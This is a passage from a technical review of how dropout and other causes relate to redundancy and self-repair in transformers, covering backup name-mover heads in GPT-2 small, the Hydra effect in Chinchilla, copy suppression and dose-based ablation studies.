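Layer dropout slightly raised the full model's loss but greatly reduced the damage from missing layers. This protection remained even though the dropout rate had gradually fallen to zero by the end of training. The model had kept the arrangement it developed while dropout penalized reliance on any one layer.

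### Where a copy is useful

These results suggest that training mainly protects against the kind of removal it includes. To show why, the table gives the chance that a transformer with two copies of a feature loses both at the same training step when p = 0.1.

| Location of the copies | Unit dropout | Head dropout | Layer dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same attention head | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Different heads in one layer | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
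| Different layers | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Under unit dropout, a second copy of a feature is as useful in the same head as anywhere else. Head dropout removes all copies in a head together, so a useful copy must be in another head, and under layer dropout it must be in another layer. If a head has 64 output units, unit dropout at a rate of 0.1 removes all of them at once with probability 10⁻⁶⁴, so training effectively never includes the loss of a head. Unit dropout could still make heads replaceable as a side effect, but it does not directly encourage this.

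Copies are only one possible form of protection. Whichever parts dropout removes, later layers train on incomplete inputs, so they could learn to compensate and take on backup roles. A late layer could also come to make only small refinements, so that the model loses little without it. None of these studies measured how the remaining heads or layers responded to a removal, so we can't tell from their results which of these happened.

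The studies also don't fully compare the kinds of dropout. Zhou and colleagues compared unit dropout with head dropout on translation quality, but didn't report how well the model with unit dropout translated with heads removed. Elhoushi and colleagues list head and unit dropout as open questions. A full test would train matching models with unit, head or layer dropout, then remove units, heads and layers from each.

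### Pruning models that never practised it

Many transformers still work after losing heads or layers that were always present in training. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reports that Michel and colleagues tested the 144 heads of the language model BERT and found that most contributed little. Earlier studies often found that one head per layer was enough, according to *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* (2026). BERT's training included ordinary dropout, so the BERT result shows only that a model can have prunable heads without head dropout.

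Layers can also be redundant. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) cites work by Gromov and colleagues, who removed up to half the layers of language models with little increase in perplexity. The paper argues that this redundancy comes from the architecture, not from a fault in training. But how well a model tolerates pruning can depend on which layers are removed. Gromov and colleagues focused on the deeper layers, whereas skipping every other layer ruined the ordinary model that Elhoushi and colleagues tested.

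Being easy to prune is also different from having duplicates. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) call a unit prunable if removing it barely changes the output, and redundant if its activity is a weighted sum of other units' activities in the same layer. They proved that a network can have more of either without having more of the other. For example, a unit is prunable but not redundant if its outgoing weights are all zero and its activity can't be written as such a sum.

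Two units can also be identical without either being able to replace the other. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2. We could replace it with two identical units whose outgoing weights are 11 and −9, which together still contribute 2. But removing one of them would change the contribution to −9 or 11. Dropout would strongly discourage this arrangement because its penalty is 202λ, compared with 2λ for two copies with weights of 1. So dropout could make existing copies more useful as spares without creating any new ones.

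Casper and colleagues found that ease of pruning and correlation between units can vary separately. They trained image classifiers of different widths without dropout or any other explicit regularisation. As width increased, networks with small random starting weights mainly became easier to prune, while the units in networks with larger starting weights mainly became more correlated with each other.

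In real models, some prunable parts do very little. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes heads that direct most of their attention to a marker at the start of the text. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head must attend to something even when nothing in the text is useful to it. The paper calls these heads "dumping grounds" and finds them concentrated in the higher layers, where pruning does least harm. In the speech models, Zhang and colleagues found heads in which each position attended almost entirely to itself. They removed six of the 48 encoder heads for this reason, and the model did no worse after retraining.

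Other models seem to spread their computation across many layers. *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that every layer of the image model DINOv2 makes only a small change to its input. At moderate levels of pruning, almost any set of parts could be removed, while in two other image models the choice mattered much more. Elhoushi and colleagues note that DINOv2's training included dropout of attention and feed-forward parts. This may have helped to spread the computation, but the three models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropout.

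A part can also have an important role that the test doesn't measure. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) pruned heads that looked redundant on a standard language-modelling benchmark. Benchmark performance stayed the same or improved, but the three models reproduced 44% to 94% less of the text they had memorised. The heads had contributed to memorisation, and no other part of the model fully took over that role.

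Even when a test measures the right role, removing heads one at a time can make duplicates look unimportant, as Kadem and Zheng point out. Testing every pair of BERT's 144 heads would take 10,296 tests, and some roles may have three or more copies. A pair test also can't distinguish a duplicate from a backup.

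## Backup attention heads in GPT-2 small

Researchers have to remove a head and watch what the other heads do to tell a duplicate from a backup. Wang, Variengien and colleagues did this in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) with GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Some heads seemed to take over when others were missing, and the researchers suggested that dropout was the reason.

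### Mary, John and the name movers

The model had to finish a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. A model can find it by listing the names, discarding the one that appears twice and outputting the other.

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. If the difference is D, the right name is e^D times as probable as the wrong one. GPT-2 small's average difference over 100,000 sentences was 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

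The researchers traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that John appears twice, and others use this to steer attention away from John. Three name mover heads then attend to Mary and copy her name to the output. These are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.

On average, the name movers placed 59% of their attention on the right name. Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

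Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names in the same way but lower the names' logits. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they reduce the model's loss on wrong predictions by making it less confident.

### Removing all three name movers

To check whether they had missed any name movers, the researchers removed the three they knew about by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. This keeps the information that a name comes next but removes which name it is.

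The name movers had the largest positive direct effects of any heads, but removing them lowered the logit difference by only 5%, to about 3.4. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured a somewhat larger drop on the same task, from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11%.

Wang and colleagues then remeasured every head's direct effect. Heads that had slightly favoured the right name before were now the main contributors. The negative name movers also opposed the right name less, and one of them, 10.7, now favoured it. Some of the recovery therefore came from heads that had stopped lowering Mary's logit.

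### Eight heads with different habits

The researchers named eight heads "backup name movers". They chose heads that had a direct effect of more than 2% after the knockout and did not belong to another group, and they described this cut-off as arbitrary. In the intact model, the eight heads behaved quite differently from each other.

| Heads | Behaviour before the knockout |
|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Similar to the name movers |
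| 10.2, 11.9 | Attend equally to Mary and John and copy both |
| 11.2 | Attends more to the first John and mainly copies that name |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second John |

Two of these backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, can't have reacted to the knockout, because they run in parallel with 9.6 and 9.9 and come before 10.0. Their outputs were the same before and after it, although later parts of the model may have made more use of them. Wang and colleagues selected heads by the size of their effect after the knockout, not by how much that effect had grown.

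Gong and colleagues measured how much the effect of removing each head increased when the name movers were absent, then ranked the heads by that increase. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based only on the intact model. The ranking no longer distinguished the backups from other heads when the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads at similar depths, even though this did similar damage.

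They also removed the name movers while holding the top-ranked heads at their original outputs. The logit difference then fell sharply, so the recovery depended on those heads changing their outputs. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, as one would expect if each group partly compensated for the loss of the other.

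### The dropout hypothesis

Wang and colleagues hypothesised that dropout caused the compensation by training the model for "robustness to dysfunctional parts". They did not test this, and wrote that the reason for the effect and its mechanism were still unclear. A direct test would compare GPT-2 small with the same model trained without dropout.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also mentions another possible explanation for the backup heads in a footnote. Training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, but heads with different roles across all kinds of text may overlap on one narrow task. Head 10.2, which copies both names, could be an example. This explanation doesn't require dropout, and researchers later reported similar compensation in Chinchilla, a model trained without dropout.

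### Where GPT-2 applied dropout

The hypothesis depends on which parts of GPT-2 dropout removed during training. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues), OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, doesn't mention a dropout rate. It says the model largely follows the original GPT and lists the changes, none of which involves dropout. The original GPT used a rate of 0.1 on its embeddings, attention and residual connections (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*), so GPT-2 very probably used 0.1 as well.

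We can't confirm from OpenAI's public code that GPT-2 was trained with dropout because the code for training is missing, as a user noted in a forum thread on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The documentation for Hugging Face's own version of the model, *GPT-2*, lists 0.1 as the default for all three kinds of dropout. Such defaults are weak evidence of how a model was trained. In *Set dropout in config.json to be 0 ?*, the user hails pointed out that a settings file for GPT-NeoX-20B listed dropout, though the model was apparently trained without any.

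The code itself, Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_gpt2*, shows what each kind of dropout can remove.

| Kind of dropout | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Embedding | Single numbers in the vector that represents each token at the start |
| Attention | The weight that one head gives to one earlier token |
| Residual | Single numbers in a layer's output, after the model has combined its 12 heads |

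Residual dropout also acts on the output of each layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. None of the three types of dropout removes a whole head, unlike the head-dropping methods tested by Zhou and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues.

Attention dropout could zero a head's output at a token, but only by removing all of the head's attention weights there. Dropout removes each weight with probability 0.1, so the probability of losing all 14 at the last token of the sentence about Mary and John is 10⁻¹⁴. This happens often only at the very start of a text, because a head has just one weight at the first token.

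### Losing Mary without losing the head

If dropout removes a name mover head's attention weight on Mary, the head can't copy her name, though it still passes on information from other tokens. For this prediction, the effect is close to removing the whole head.

A rough calculation suggests that attention dropout disturbs the name signal much more than residual dropout does. At p = 0.1, the penalty strength λ is 1/9. If a head gets the whole name signal from its weight on Mary, attention dropout gives the head's contribution a standard deviation of √λ, or 33% of its mean. Residual dropout acts on 768 separate numbers. If each carries an equal share of the signal, the standard deviation is √(λ/768), or about 1.2% of the mean. The true figure for residual dropout is probably higher because the shares are uneven, but most of the pressure on name movers should still come from attention dropout.

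This pressure favours several name movers. If three heads contribute equally and dropout removes each head's attention to "Mary" independently, the standard deviation of their total contribution falls from 33% to 19%. Dropout may help explain why GPT-2 has three name movers instead of one, but these heads duplicate one another's role.

For dropout to explain the backups, heads in later layers must also have learned to respond when the name is missing. They could have learned this because heads in layers 10 and 11 receive the output of layer 9, so training can reward a head that supplies Mary's name when 9.6 or 9.9 does not. The second unit in Helmbold and Long's two-input network similarly switches on only when the first input is missing. But nobody has shown that training GPT-2 with dropout favours such a response over plain copies.

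The backup heads would also have to respond to a larger loss than dropout usually causes. Dropout cuts at least one of the three name movers off from Mary on 27% of predictions, but it cuts off all three on only 0.1%. GPT-2's training data contained about 8 million documents, so even the rarer event must have happened many times. This makes the hypothesis more plausible than if dropout had acted only on single numbers in the heads' outputs.

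### Treating an ablation as a dose

One explanation for the knockout result is that a backup head switches on when the name movers fail. Another is that the name movers' signal constantly suppresses the head, and removing the signal releases it. Comparing the intact model with the ablated one can't distinguish between these explanations because it measures the head at only two points.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the signal gradually instead. In most of their experiments, they asked models whether a statement was true or false. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two neurons, which they called the core, carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer.

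They then set a core neuron's activation to various values v. If its normal activation on a statement is a, and m is the midpoint between a and its activation on the partner statement, the dose is

$$d=\frac{v-m}{a-m}$$

Ahmad and colleagues call the dose λ, which is unrelated to the λ of the dropout penalty. Suppose the neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. On the true statement, leaving the activation at 5 is a dose of 1. Setting it to 3 is a dose of 0, which removes the signal because 3 is equally far from both values. Setting it to 1 is a dose of −1, which reverses the signal.

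Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −1.5, which is more than a full reversal. Ordinary ablations can therefore do more than remove a signal, and the size of their effect varies between sentences. In GPT-2 small, replacing the output of head 9.6 with its average gave a dose close to 0 for the typical sentence pair, but for 40% of pairs the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1.

### A neuron that opposes the answer

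At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution E of components in later layers. They replaced the component's activation with its value on the partner statement and recorded how much the right answer's advantage in logits fell. A positive E means the component supports the right answer, and a negative E means it opposes it. They found that

$$E=\text{own}+\gamma d$$

was a good approximation for doses between −1 and 1. The first term is what the component contributes from other sources of information. The slope γ measures how strongly, and in which direction, the core's signal affects the answer through the component.

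The fitted line gives contributions of own = −0.33 and γ = −0.73 for one neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B on true statements.

| Dose | State of the core's signal | Neuron's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intact | −1.06 |
| ½ | Halved | −0.70 |
| 0 | Removed | −0.33 |
| −½ | Half reversed | 0.03 |
| −1 | Fully reversed | 0.40 |

An ordinary ablation that happened to give a dose of 0 would show the neuron's contribution rising by 0.73. The neuron opposed the right answer throughout and only opposed it less when the signal was gone, but the rise would make it appear to compensate for the loss. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

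The researchers tested 81 components in Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The slope was reliably different from zero in 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. These proportions may not be typical, because the researchers chose components whose weights raise or lower the logits of words such as "true" and "false".

The researchers fitted each line to doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of the range over which a component's contribution varied. A curve through the same three points made better predictions, so the relationship is not exactly straight, but it is smooth. A component that switched on suddenly would have given a different pattern. The responses levelled off beyond a dose of −1, so the line applies only within the normal range of activations.

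This account is simpler than earlier ones. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found imperfect self-repair in models of many sizes and families. They attributed it partly to neurons and partly to layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream and so strengthens the remaining signals when one is missing. In their own experiments, Ahmad and colleagues found that this rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change.

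### The dose test on GPT-2's heads

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on the GPT-2 small circuit, using pairs of sentences with the two names swapped. They varied the signal from name movers 9.6 and 9.9 together and measured the ten heads they were studying in layers 10 and 11.

| Head | Role | Slope γ | Follows the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes |
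| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.6 | Backup, but not one of the original eight | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No, curved |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | No, too weak |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | No, too weak |

All seven heads that follow the line have negative slopes. This is partly a matter of definition, because a head that compensates contributes more to the right name as the signal weakens, and if it does so along a straight line, its slope must be negative. In the intact model the dose is 1, so the part of the head's contribution that depends on the signal equals the slope γ and works against the right name.

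A head with a negative slope can still favour the right name overall. A head with own = 0.15 and γ = −0.10 would contribute 0.05 in the intact model and 0.15 with the name movers' signal removed. It would favour Mary in both cases, but the signal would reduce its contribution. Head 10.0, itself a name mover, also has a negative slope.

The mechanism is clearest for head 10.7. Ahmad and colleagues cite McDougall and colleagues' finding that this head lowers the logit of whatever token the model is predicting. When heads 9.6 and 9.9 write Mary's name more strongly, 10.7 has more to suppress.

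The other heads are less well understood. A head's query determines which tokens it attends to, and heads whose query weights lined up better with the name movers' output tended to have steeper slopes, with a rank correlation of 0.82. The weights that determine what a head copies showed no such relationship. The name movers may therefore affect later heads by changing where those heads attend, although ten heads are too few to be sure.

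The slope of head 10.7 is more than twice the other six combined. This is only a rough comparison, because one head's effect can pass through another. Head 11.10, for example, gave a curved response because it received much of the signal through 10.7, and the response became straight when the researchers also controlled 10.7. Even so, much of the apparent backup in this circuit may come from 10.7 suppressing Mary's name less when the name movers are gone.

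The original backups account for less of the response than you might expect from their name. Of the eight, four follow the line, two barely respond, and two are in layer 9, where the signal can't reach them. Among the four that most resembled name movers, only head 10.10 had a measurable slope, and it was small. However, Ahmad and colleagues left the third name mover, 10.0, free to respond, so their test doesn't show what these heads do when all three name movers are missing.

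### Spare heads or restrained ones

A backup head may be idle until the name movers are removed, or it may have two opposite effects that cancel in the intact model. For example, a head with own = 0.1 and γ = −0.1 would contribute nothing in the intact model and 0.1 with the signal removed. Gong and colleagues call these heads dormant, but they compared each head with the name movers present and absent, so their results fit either description.

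If the dose account is right, these heads still act as backups in the sense that they contribute more when another head is missing. But they should also contribute more in ordinary text whenever the name movers' signal is weaker, even when no head is missing.

Training may therefore have produced heads that counteract an earlier signal rather than spare heads, and dropout could favour such heads. Suppose dropout makes an earlier signal of strength S vary with variance λS². If a later head adds γ times the same signal, the variance becomes λ(1 + γ)²S². A slope of γ = −0.5 would cut the variance to a quarter, provided that other sources made up the lost strength without adding much noise. Hedging against wrong predictions, which Wang and colleagues suggested for the negative name movers, could produce the same kind of head without dropout. Ahmad and colleagues studied models after training,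 so their results don't favour either cause.

Their evidence also comes from narrow tasks, in which the model chooses between two kinds of answer at a single token. On GPT-2, the comparison between heads the signal can reach and heads it can't was somewhat fragile. When the researchers left the intact dose out of the fit, a head in layer 8 passed the test even though the signal can't reach it, and two later heads stopped passing.

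Ahmad and colleagues accept that some components may really be inactive until another one is missing. Such a component would contribute almost nothing over a range of doses, then start contributing once the signal had fallen far enough. Longer generated text would be a good place to look for one, because many signals can fail there at different times.

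## Compensation in language models trained without dropout

A language model trained without dropout can still compensate for missing parts, which suggests that dropout is not the only cause of backups. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without any form of dropout, including methods that skip whole layers. When the researchers removed the attention output of one layer, attention in a later layer often contributed more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace any it lost.

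### Comparing direct and total effects

The 1,209 prompts came from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. Each gave a subject and a relation for the model to complete, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is baseball. McGrath and colleagues tracked the logit of the intact model's top answer relative to the average logit of all tokens.

The researchers measured the direct and total effects of each layer's attention. For the direct effect, they calculated how much the combined output of the layer's heads added to the answer's logit by itself. For the total effect, they replaced that output with its value on another prompt, let every later layer respond, and recorded how far the logit fell. Single replacements gave noisy results, so they used 15 different prompts each time. They measured both effects for the feed-forward blocks too.

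For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. This was unexpected, because replacing a layer's output can also disrupt the layers after it, which should make the total effect at least as large. To find out why, the researchers recalculated the direct effect of every later part of the model after each replacement and added up the changes.

| Contribution to the answer's logit | Intact model | Early attention replaced |
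|---|---|---|
| Early attention | 2.0 | 0 |
| Later attention | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Later feed-forward blocks | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The replacement takes away 2.0, but the logit falls by only 0.6 because the later parts add 1.4 more than before. They restore 70% of the loss, roughly what McGrath and colleagues found at the middle layers, where compensation was strongest.

At layer 23 of 32, a straight line relating compensation to direct effect explained 92% of the variance, so compensation was predictable but not necessarily complete. If later layers always restored 70% of the loss, for example, the line would explain 100% of the variance even though 30% of the loss remained. The slope was below 1 at every layer after the 13th, so compensation there was incomplete on average.

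The relationship did not hold near either end of the model. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, since they work mainly by supplying later layers with information. The last layers had few layers after them that could respond.

### Taking over or easing off

In the table, half of the compensation comes from later attention contributing more, and half from feed-forward blocks suppressing the answer less. Only the first half resembles a backup. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model whose output is y = x + f, where x is an early component that normally equals u, and f is the later response.

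| Pattern | Later response f | Output when x = u | Output when x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −x | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 if x = u, otherwise u | u | u |

Removing the early component leaves the output unchanged under both erasure and self-repair. In erasure, a later part always cancelled the component's effect on the output, whereas in self-repair the component did affect the output and a later part replaced it after the removal.

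Chinchilla showed signs of both patterns. In one example, replacing the attention output of layer 18 made attention in layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers barely changed, and feed-forward blocks that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less. Attention played a larger part in the response when the replaced layer was early in the model, but by layer 22 the feed-forward blocks predicted the response better. At layer 23, almost all of the response came from feed-forward blocks lowering the logit less.

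The 92% figure therefore mostly reflects weaker suppression, not spare heads taking over. The evidence for takeover comes from earlier layers and a few detailed examples, and it is fairly coarse because the experiments replaced the output of all the heads in a layer at once. We can't tell which heads took over, or whether the same heads would do so on other prompts.

### What follows for GPT-2

McGrath and colleagues write that they "disprove" Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that dropout caused self-repair in GPT-2 small. They found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, and one such model is enough to show that dropout isn't necessary for it. But dropout may still have contributed to self-repair in GPT-2. Condensation, for example, can arise from small initial weights or weight decay, but Zhang and Xu showed that dropout can cause it too.

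The result weakens the case for dropout as an explanation. Wang and colleagues proposed it to explain the surprising backups in GPT-2. If language models compensate without dropout too, those backups are less surprising and give little reason to suspect dropout in particular. Dropout could still have made the compensation stronger or changed its form.

Chinchilla is more than 50 times as large as GPT-2 small, and the experiments on the two models used different tasks, removed different parts and measured compensation differently. So even if one model compensated more than the other, we couldn't attribute the difference to dropout.

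### Removing single heads in six models

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* covers more models and more varied text. Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text. They usually did this over a million tokens from the Pile, a large training dataset. They did not group the models by dropout, but other sources help with that grouping.

| Models | Dropout during training |
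|---|---|
| GPT-2 small and medium | Very probably, at a rate of 0.1 |
| Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B | None |
| Llama-7B | Probably none |

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) state in *Copy Suppression* that the open Pythia models they studied had no dropout. The evidence that Llama-7B had none is indirect. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that Microsoft's Phi-3 has dropout blocks despite being based on Llama 2, which implies that Llama 2 lacks them.

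Self-repair appeared in both groups. Rushing and Nanda measured it as

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}$$

where DE is the head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token. If a head adds 0.5 to that logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. For each head, they concentrated on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, so that they would be measuring its main role and not noise.

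Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Later parts of the model sometimes restored very little and sometimes restored more than the head had contributed, in which case removing the head improved the prediction. For head 20.14 in Pythia-410M, the head's direct effect had no clear relationship to the damage from removing it. The orderly pattern that McGrath and colleagues found at layer 23 therefore doesn't extend to every individual head.

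### Repair by rescaling

Some repair occurred even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. Attention and feed-forward blocks run in parallel in this model, so no block comes after those heads, and only the final layer normalisation could have produced this repair.

Normalisation divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a useful head usually makes the stream shorter, which lowers this number to S′ and strengthens everything that remains. If nothing else responds, the change in the correct token's logit is

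$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Rescaling adds 0.2 to the logit and removing the head subtracts 0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in scale offsets almost 40% of the loss.

Across many layers and models, rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda consider this a rough figure, partly because they limited each token's value to between 0 and 100% to keep extreme cases from dominating the average. An average of 30% could mean that rescaling repairs a moderate share of the effect on most tokens, or all of it on 30% of tokens and none on the rest.

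The size of the effect also depends on the ablation method. Setting a head's output to zero can reduce the residual stream's norm more than replacing the output with another realistic one. Reversing a signal need not reduce the norm, which may partly explain why rescaling mattered so little in the dose study by Ahmad and colleagues.

Rescaling can cause self-repair in any model with this kind of normalisation, whether or not it was trained with dropout. A study of how dropout affects self-repair should therefore measure the repair both with the scale fixed and with it free to change.

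Rushing and Nanda warn that other apparent repairs may also be side effects of ablation, which can put a model into a state that no real text would produce. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) addresses part of this concern in an image model by comparing the removal of a block with disturbances of the same size that are unrelated to what the block computed. Compensation depended on the block's content, not on the size of the disturbance, so it was more than a general reaction to damage.

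### Neurons that oppose the answer

Rushing and Nanda traced some of the reduced suppression to individual neurons that behave like the counterweights in the dose study. A few neurons in the last feed-forward block often accounted for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, this block has 11,008 neurons, and the one that contributed most made up for 10% of head 30.8's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. In most of the models tested, the neurons that contributed most to the repair had suppressed the correct answer before the ablation.

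The neurons that compensated most varied from token to token. When Rushing and Nanda removed one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. They also estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the last block changed their contributions, many by small amounts that largely cancelled out. A few neurons can therefore account for most of the net repair even when many others respond.

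### Copy suppression without dropout

McDougall and colleagues found similar suppression in attention heads. After the words "All's fair in love and", earlier layers of GPT-2 small predict "love", copying it from the text. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. This copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output across ordinary web text.

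When McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers in the Mary-and-John task, heads 10.7 and 11.10 had less copying to suppress, which accounted for 39% of the self-repair. The backup heads attended less to a name when the name movers were copying it, so after the removal they attended to it more and copied it themselves.

McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in the Pythia models, which shows that it can develop without dropout. It was weaker there than in GPT-2. Dropout may explain the difference, but so may GPT-2's use of the same matrix to represent input tokens and to score output tokens. Pythia uses two separate matrices. Sharing one matrix can make a model tend to repeat the current token, and copy suppression may develop partly to prevent this.

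In the 2024 version of the paper, McDougall and colleagues note that the strongest suppressing heads they found were all in models with a shared matrix. They also found copy suppression in models as large as Pythia-6B and, in a weaker form, in Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They suggest that models with more heads spread copy suppression across more of them.

They offer two other reasons these heads might form, neither involving dropout. One is that the heads reduce overconfidence. Removing head 10.7's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident, which fits this idea but doesn't show that the head formed for that reason.

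The other is to correct indiscriminate copying by earlier parts of the model. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) supports this explanation, reporting that copying came before suppression in the training of Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, the models did worse than chance for a period. At its lowest point, Pythia-160M had a logit difference of −0.76, meaning it favoured the repeated, wrong name. Suppression that develops to correct copying would produce self-repair as a by-product, even if no part of the model was ever missing during training.

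### Parts that fail during training

McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect puzzling because layers aren't removed when people use a model. They conjectured that training sometimes breaks a component, which would act as "natural dropout" and favor models that still work without it. They did not test this.

Components sometimes lose their roles during training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed the heads in Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, head 5.9 stopped continuing sequences such as days of the week, just as head 11.0 began to do so more strongly. The model's performance stayed broadly stable throughout. Tigges and colleagues consider it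 plausible that self-repair helped, but leave the question open.

These changes seem too rare to work like dropout. Each training step used 2.1 million tokens, so head 4.6 was a name mover for about 12,000 steps and lost that role once. With attention dropout at a rate of 0.1, a head loses its connection to any given earlier token on a tenth of all predictions.

Training adjusts weights to reduce the current loss, so it doesn't reward a backup that will be useful only after some future failure. Dropout removes parts of the network before the loss is calculated, so a backup can reduce the current loss. Without dropout, if a head gradually loses its role, another can learn that role as the need arises, without having been a backup beforehand. The new head could also learn the role first and make the old one unnecessary.

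Frequent small disturbances would be a more promising source of natural dropout, since every update changes the whole network slightly. The closest evidence in simpler networks is discouraging, though it concerns condensation rather than self-repair. Zhang and Xu found that noisy updates from small batches caused no significant condensation.

Researchers could test this more directly with the Pythia checkpoints by removing head 4.6 shortly before it lost its role and checking whether the heads that later replaced it already responded to the removal. If they did, the model had backups in advance; otherwise, the replacements probably developed only when they were needed.

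Self-repair can change with training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that during further training on the Mary-and-John task, the self-repair of name mover 9.9 grew steadily until an abrupt shift. This may not mean that the model became better at repair. If the head's direct effect also grew, there was more to restore, and the amount of repair could rise even if the model restored the same fraction of the lost effect.

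### Superposition as an explanation

McGrath and colleagues mention superposition as another possible cause but do not explain how it would work. A component that writes one feature may also slightly activate others whose directions overlap with that feature's, and later parts may learn to subtract this interference. If the component were removed, the later parts would no longer need to subtract anything, so they would appear to compensate.

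This could explain why suppression weakens, but not why attention in layer 20 of Chinchilla became more active. None of the studies above measured whether models with more superposition show more self-repair. Dropout generally reduced superposition in toy autoencoders with sparse features. If it does the same in language models, this explanation implies that dropout should reduce this kind of self-repair, contrary to the dropout hypothesis.

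### Gradual improvement across layers

Rushing and Nanda tentatively favour the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a rough prediction and each layer reduces the remaining error. Removing a component leaves a larger error for later layers to reduce. For example, if each of nine later layers corrected 12.5% of the error left by the layer before it, together they would correct about 70% of the initial error. Self-repair would then be part of the model's ordinary operation and would not require dropout or backup components.

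The backup name movers in GPT-2 small also copy names in ordinary text, even when nothing has been removed from the model. In the Mary-and-John task, they began copying names when the researchers gave them the input that the name movers normally receive. This suggests that several heads can copy names, and that later heads do so less once an earlier one has done it.

Some heads also respond to their own output. When Rushing and Nanda added the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium back into its input, the head's direct effect fell, and adding more reduced it further. This would be expected if the output also indicates that the head's task has already been done. However, other heads became stronger in the same test.

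The hypothesis doesn't fit all the evidence. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, get little or no self-repair. Tasks that require several heads to work in sequence are also hard to repeat in every later layer. In the Chinchilla examples, the attention response was concentrated in one later layer, whereas the simplest version of the hypothesis predicts small corrections in many layers.

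Using iterative inference to explain self-repair can also be circular. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) cites self-repair as evidence for iterative inference, so we need other evidence for that hypothesis before we can use it to explain self-repair.

### Layers that correct the layer before

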